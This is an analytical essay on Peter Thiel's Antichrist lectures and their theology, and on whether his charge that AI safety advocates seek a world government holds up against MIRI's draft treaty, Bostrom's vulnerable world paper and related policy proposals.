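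Most of the lectures' political argument is already here, including the fear of a zero-sum world. Thiel doubts that representative democracy could survive in such a world, because it depends on compromises that benefit both sides. He now presents growth as a condition for democracy, a gentler view than he took in 2009, when he presented democracy as an obstacle to freedom.

Thiel's theology is about order and chaos. In Genesis, God separates the land from the waters, and in Revelation the sea disappears. Thiel therefore has some sympathy for Goethe's Faust, who sells his soul but spends his last years reclaiming land from the sea. He thinks God may work through people to build part of the kingdom of heaven on earth, and he would rather Christians allied with optimistic atheists than with pessimistic ones.

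He also complains that Hollywood never makes a film whose arch-villain is "a Luddite, an environmental extremist, or an FDA regulator". Ten years later he described such a villain in his Antichrist lectures, giving Yudkowsky and Thunberg as examples and including the FDA among his warnings. In the 2015 essay, though, Thiel doesn't mention the Antichrist. He acknowledges that technology has "many perils" but says nothing about a world government that might arise to control them.

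### Yudkowsky's institute

Yudkowsky was an optimistic atheist when Thiel began funding him. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes a book on OpenAI's history, *The Optimist*, which dates the first support to 2005. Yudkowsky's organisation was then called the Singularity Institute and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2006, Thiel and Yudkowsky joined the inventor Ray Kurzweil in creating the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which over six years became a prominent meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. Thiel gave about $1.6 million in all, according to the institute's list of donors.

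Yudkowsky already thought AI was dangerous in 2005, when the institute was working on how to make a superhuman AI friendly to people, so that belief alone can't explain why Thiel broke with him. Yudkowsky's remedy later changed. In 2022 he wrote that humanity was very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and by 2025 he was calling for an international treaty to rein in "all the companies simultaneously". Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2024 that the people around the institute had lost their old enthusiasm for building AI.

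Thiel's own view of what was at stake had also changed. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a neutral summary of his position written for effective altruists, he argues that the Antichrist will create a stagnant global state and that AI is the only promising way to avoid stagnation. On this view, a worldwide halt to AI would rule out that escape. Yudkowsky does not see AI as an escape because he expects it to kill everyone.

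### The katechon

Thiel's interest in the katechon, the force that holds back the Antichrist, also comes from Schmitt, probably by way of Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian Catholic theologian who started working on Schmitt at Stanford in 1991–92 and gave a conference paper on the katechon in 1994. Farrow says in *Corrupting the Katechon* that Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, quoting the Austrian magazine Falter, reports that Thiel arranged through Palaver to give four lectures to about twenty theologians at the University of Innsbruck, with four hours set aside for each lecture. The meeting took place on 19 and 20 August 2025, less than a month before the San Francisco series.

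Schmitt put the katechon to political use. He thought one could identify the restraining power in each period, and Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* traces his list from the Roman Empire through the medieval German emperors to the Third Reich. A state on that list has a Christian excuse for a good deal of violence, because it is holding off something worse.

Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, objects to this in Girard's terms. He argues that the katechon uses some violence to prevent much more, much as scapegoating did. Societies may need such a power, but it is human, and Christians shouldn't treat it or any empire as sacred. As a recent example, he cites a council chaired by Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, which in March 2024 declared Russia's war in Ukraine a "holy war" and called Russia a katechon. He worries that Trump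 and Vance are pushing the United States towards a similar idea of empire.

Palaver credits Thiel with seeing part of the danger. According to Palaver, Thiel often says that the katechon can easily turn into the Antichrist, because a frightened world may want a protector so strong that it is indistinguishable from a world state. Thiel has also warned against "immanentizing" the katechon, which roughly means expecting a worldly power to provide what only God can. Palaver thinks this is mistaken, since the katechon was always a worldly power. Thiel's warning that the katechon can become the Antichrist also makes his position harder to act on. If America could become what it is supposed to restrain, then strengthening it against a world state carries some of the same risk as strengthening international institutions.

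The two men disagree most about those institutions. Palaver thinks nations can limit their sovereignty and live in unity without forming a centralised world state. The Vienna Festival, which invited both men to a public debate in 2026, describes Palaver as wanting a "world authority with effective means". Thiel doesn't believe such an authority would stay limited.

In Rome, Paolo Benanti, the priest and papal adviser, accused Thiel of a "heresy against the liberal consensus", which is more a political charge than a doctrinal one. Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, also objected. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* complains that he arranges theological terms "as though on a chessboard", with the katechon standing for Constantine, the old Latin Mass and stable wealth. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* goes further and says that his Antichrist represents his business competitors.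 That doesn't fit the people he names, since neither Thunberg nor Yudkowsky competes with him.

### "The Pope and the Antichrist"

Thiel answered Rome with the July 2026 essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things. The essay is about two German-speaking theologians. Thiel and Wolfe mention AI once, in a list of dangers that frighten the young, and never discuss how to regulate it. Lichtenberg presented the essay in Fortune as a portrait of the technology regulator, but it contains no such portrait, and Lichtenberg seems to have read the San Francisco lectures into it.

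The first is Joseph Ratzinger, who became Pope Benedict XVI. Thiel and Wolfe argue that he believed he was living in the end times and spent most of his life hinting at it. They start with his 1957 study of Bonaventure, a medieval theologian who thought that Christians should watch for signs of the end even though they can't know the date. They then cite a 1988 lecture in New York and the Lenten meditations on the Antichrist that he invited a cardinal to give at the Vatican in 2007. Their best evidence comes from after his resignation, when he wrote in a 2015 letter to a Slovak politician that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding" and spoke to his biographer in similar terms in 2018.

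The other theologian is Hans Küng, Ratzinger's colleague at the University of Tübingen in the 1960s. Thiel and Wolfe believe Ratzinger suspected him of being the Antichrist. Küng promoted a "World Ethos", a set of moral principles that all religions could share, because he thought there could be no peace among nations without peace among religions. Thiel and Wolfe compare this with the "peace and safety" of Thessalonians and with Solovyov's Antichrist, who promises peace and holds an honorary doctorate from Tübingen. In a 2004 debate, Ratzinger referred readers to a hostile essay by his friend Robert Spaemann on Küng's project.

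This shows that Benedict disliked the project, at least at one time, but not that he thought Küng was the Antichrist. In September 2005, a few months after his election, he invited Küng to a long private meeting, and the Vatican then issued a statement praising Küng's work on shared moral values. A common ethic is also different from a government.

Farrow calls their opening claim, that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist, "odd (and untrue)". They end by criticizing Benedict's caution, which they consider his great mistake, and ask who can hope for "salvation in philosophical reticence" when "the time is short and the hour late". Thiel used almost the same words in 2004 to explain how Girard would answer Strauss's belief that wise men should keep dangerous truths to themselves. He sided with Girard then too, telling Christian leaders to part with Strauss and remember that "one day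 all will be revealed", but in 2026 he was still giving the lectures behind closed doors.

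## How have AI safety advocates and others answered, and does the argument hold?

Thiel gave his lectures behind closed doors, but his accusations still reached the people he accused, who have said little in reply. In a one-sentence statement that appears in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), Yudkowsky said he understood that authorities in several denominations considered Thiel's views incompatible with "conventional Christian belief". That may be right, but it doesn't address whether a treaty on AI could lead to tyranny. Detailed replies are hard to find from Bostrom, from Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book with Yudkowsky, or from Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, two widely read bloggers on AI risk. Thiel's charge is about what these people want governments to do, so their side's published proposals are a better guide to whether it holds.

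### The argument without the Antichrist

The neutral summary written for effective altruists also restates Thiel's argument in secular terms. In this version, totalitarian governments often come to power by claiming that they need authority to protect society from a greater threat. An early warning sign is people demanding large sacrifices to prevent a small danger. AI safety fits this description, because AI won't transform the world and governments will probably regulate it out of existence anyway, while slowing it down would take away our only promising source of growth. So people should accept somewhat more risk from new technology in return for more growth.

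Peter Clarke, one of Thiel's sympathisers, likes Thiel's reasoning about tyrants who promise protection, and thinks Yudkowsky would do enormous harm if AI could solve the world's greatest problems. But in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Theory Is Misguided*, he says that prophecy muddies thinking and at worst inspires fanaticism.

The premise about totalitarian governments is true but incomplete. The Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to suspend civil liberties. But the British government also took sweeping powers over people and property in May 1940. The threat it described was real, and voters removed Churchill five years later. Someone who looked only at the powers the two governments demanded would have had trouble telling them apart. The test for spotting tyrants works only if you already know how big the danger is, so whether the argument holds depends almost entirely on its claims about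 the danger of AI.

Those claims are in tension. If AI matters as little as Thiel thinks, slowing it down would do little harm. He can answer that even a modest source of growth is valuable when there is no other. But he would then be asking people to risk catastrophe for a gain that he doubts will end the stagnation.

### Do they want a world government?

Thiel exaggerates when he claims that AI safety advocates want "to stop science". Jon Bateman, introducing Soares on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, summarised Soares's demand as an internationally agreed "binding freeze on most advanced AI research". That would be drastic for AI research but would leave most of science alone.

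Whether anyone wants a world government depends on the proposal. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to one of the mildest, the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to work together on understanding the risks. The declaration has no inspectors or courts to enforce it, so a government that changes its mind can stop cooperating. Most shared principles never lead to binding rules, though Thiel could reply that binding rules start with shared principles.

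Yudkowsky and Soares want much more. The website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer as an illustration. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. About thirty models, starting with GPT-4, had already passed ten times that amount by 2025, according to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, in its *Summary* (2026) of a later version. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site.

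A new international agency would run this system under a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. With the council's approval, the agency could inspect a suspected site on 24 hours' notice. It might also track the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted research. It would have no army and no authority outside AI and the chips AI runs on, so states would enforce the rules. They would penalise their own researchers and could impose sanctions on other countries. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb AI facilities, even in countries that had never signed. The draft forbids states to use such action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.

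A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much easier to leave because it requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

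So the treaty wouldn't create a world government, but Thiel's complaint that a world state has no outside does apply to its control of AI. His fear of an authority that monitors every keystroke applies less well, because an ordinary home computer is far below the treaty's limit of sixteen chips. But that limit is also far below an enormous data centre, and MIRI compares it to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. MIRI expects better algorithms and hardware to keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous AI would need, so both versions of the treaty restrict research into more efficient training. If such research continued in secret, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines, and the system would become more like the one Thiel describes.

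The later version begins with only the United States and China, which would have to agree on every major decision. Because each rival could block the other, this is a real safeguard against a single ruler, though smaller countries might find it less reassuring. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also envisages postponing superintelligence for potentially decades, and exceptional powers could be abused over so long a period.

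### Bostrom's black ball

Thiel's best evidence is Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines physicists having found an easy way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a very wide range of motives.

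He considers four ways to make such a world safe. Governments could restrict technology, change the range of people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. In a 2022 talk, Thiel read the list aloud as a four-part programme. Robinson also brought up the paper. In The Singju Post's transcript of the Hoover interview, he quotes Bostrom's phrase "effective global governance" just after discussing the 1946 film about the atomic bomb.

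Thiel's interpretation has some basis, since Bostrom thinks the first two methods are limited and concentrates on policing and governance. In the worst case, police with near-total surveillance would enforce his solution on everyone. No state could safely leave, because a single exempt country might be enough for a disaster.

But Thiel leaves out Bostrom's qualifications. Bostrom describes what a vulnerable world would need, and he considers it an open question whether we live in one. He also says that any benefits of surveillance and global governance must be weighed against their dangers, and warns that "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

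A better objection to Bostrom than Thiel's is that a government with the power to prevent every catastrophe might use it mainly to stay in charge. It might also develop the most destructive weapons while keeping them from everyone else. A world state could then increase the risk of Armageddon as well as being a tyranny.

### Is the threat small?

Thiel's comparison of AI with the internet of the late 1990s seems to understate what AI can do. The early internet helped engineers share their work, but AI already does some of that work by writing software. An AI that could also do AI research could speed up the development of its successors.

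Thiel himself is unsure whether AI will end the stagnation. He told Douthat that a lack of intelligence may not be what holds society back, since there are already plenty of clever people and things have been stuck for other reasons. If he is right, even very capable AI might add little to growth while regulators and institutions stay as they are. But the obstacles that slow a new medicine or reactor don't necessarily slow a cyberattack, so Thiel's doubts about AI's benefits don't show that its risks are small.

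Some of the people building AI are worried too. In September 2026, Tuddenham reports, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, publicly supported him. All three have invested heavily in making AI more capable, so it is hard to dismiss them as Luddites. They weren't asking for a world state, but companies that agree to slow down together need some way to find out whether a competitor is cheating.

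### Motives and models

The leaders of AI companies might also benefit from a general slowdown, because rivals would find it harder to overtake them. Thiel's critics say his position serves his own interests too. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist a "composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", and points out that Palantir and the AI companies in Thiel's network benefit from light regulation. Gizmodo also finds his picture of the apocalypse self-serving. In Arc Magazine, Jay Michaelson sums up the Antichrist as "anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel".

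Thiel has a lot to gain from weak regulation, though he was writing about the Antichrist long before there was much of an AI industry to regulate. His motives can't settle whether he is right, but they are a reason to look for what he has left out, such as Bostrom's warnings about tyranny, and Amodei's essay warrants the same scrutiny.

Lonsdale defends Thiel's method more than his conclusions. He compares it to learning a complicated game, in which you start with a simple, flawed model and improve it as you play. On this view, the Antichrist is a model for thinking about how a state that promised total safety might arise, and nobody has to believe that a seven-headed beast will come out of the sea. Lonsdale also thinks Thiel has earned a hearing because he recognised the importance of Facebook, Trump and Vance early.

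Thiel's record is a reason to listen to him, but picking companies and politicians is a different skill from predicting world governments, and Lonsdale, his friend and business partner, lists only the successes. Lonsdale's point about models is more useful. He says people should confront the dangers while resisting the idea that only a single planetary regime can save them, and many supporters of AI regulation could agree. But a model improves only if its users notice when it is wrong, and Thiel hasn't said what sort of AI agreement would count as safe.

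### Putting numbers in

The simple model below uses a few invented numbers to illustrate the choice. It assumes that a catastrophe and a world dictatorship would be equally bad and that at most one of them will happen.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous, no coordination | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| AI is very dangerous, with coordination | 4% | 5% | 9% |
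| AI is less dangerous, no coordination | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| AI is less dangerous, with coordination | 1% | 5% | 6% |

In the first pair, coordination lowers the total risk from 12% to 9%, so it is worth having. In the second, it raises the total from 4% to 6%, so people would be better off without it. Coordination has the same effect on the risk of tyranny in both pairs. The result changes only because the second pair starts with a lower risk of catastrophe.

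The two sides disagree most about the probability of catastrophe if AI development goes ahead. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so it would put the probability far above 10%. Thiel's view of AI suggests a much lower probability, although he has never given a figure.

They also disagree about how much coordination would help. Thiel says that the Chinese Communist Party won't listen to the pope, implying that an agreement would hold back the West and barely reduce the danger. MIRI's answer is to make China one of the two founding members and to verify how both countries use their chips. If China refused to join, Thiel's objection would be much stronger.

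How much AI governance would raise the risk of tyranny depends on the proposal. A promise like the Bletchley Declaration would barely raise it, a treaty backed by military force would raise it more, and worldwide surveillance would raise it a great deal. Thiel would add that slower growth raises the risk further by making people fight over what there is. He treats all these proposals as steps towards the same world state, and so avoids estimating the risk of each.

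The comparison also depends on the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. In the first pair, coordination reduces the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points and increases the risk of tyranny by three, so it stops being worthwhile if tyranny is more than twice as bad as catastrophe. Somebody who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be that much worse than extinction could therefore accept a high estimate of AI risk and still oppose the treaty. Most people would probably consider extinction worse, because survivors of a dictatorship have at least some chance of overthrowing it.

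### Tyranny without a treaty

The table is also based on the assumption that tyranny starts out unlikely and coordination makes it more likely. Several writers on AI safety share Thiel's fear of concentrated power but doubt that assumption.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, comes closest to Thiel's concerns in her 2025 essay *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*. She borrows "dynamist" from the writer Virginia Postrel, who uses it for people who trust open-ended experiment and competition more than central control. Toner takes the risks of AI seriously, but worries that many popular ways of reducing them would concentrate control over the technology. She wants safety measures that still let many people experiment. Her criticism is more useful to policymakers than Thiel's because it distinguishes between kinds of regulation.

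Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how a world state could arise without a treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If AI then improved itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become so much more powerful than everyone else that it would in effect be a world government. Forethought considers this least likely for a private company, because the company's government starts with far more hard power and can monitor it. A project led by a single government would have no more powerful body at home to monitor it.

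This could reverse the effect of coordination in the table. Suppose an uncontrolled race has a 6% chance of ending in dictatorship, and an agreement that keeps any one project from pulling ahead reduces it to 5%. Coordination then lowers both risks, so there is reason to coordinate even if AI is the less dangerous kind.

Thiel has partly accepted this point. When an audience member asked him about AI and centralisation, he said that if everything depended on the next generation of language models, power would probably end up with a small number of players. He said he found this uncomfortable, but he questioned whether AI would be the only technology that mattered.
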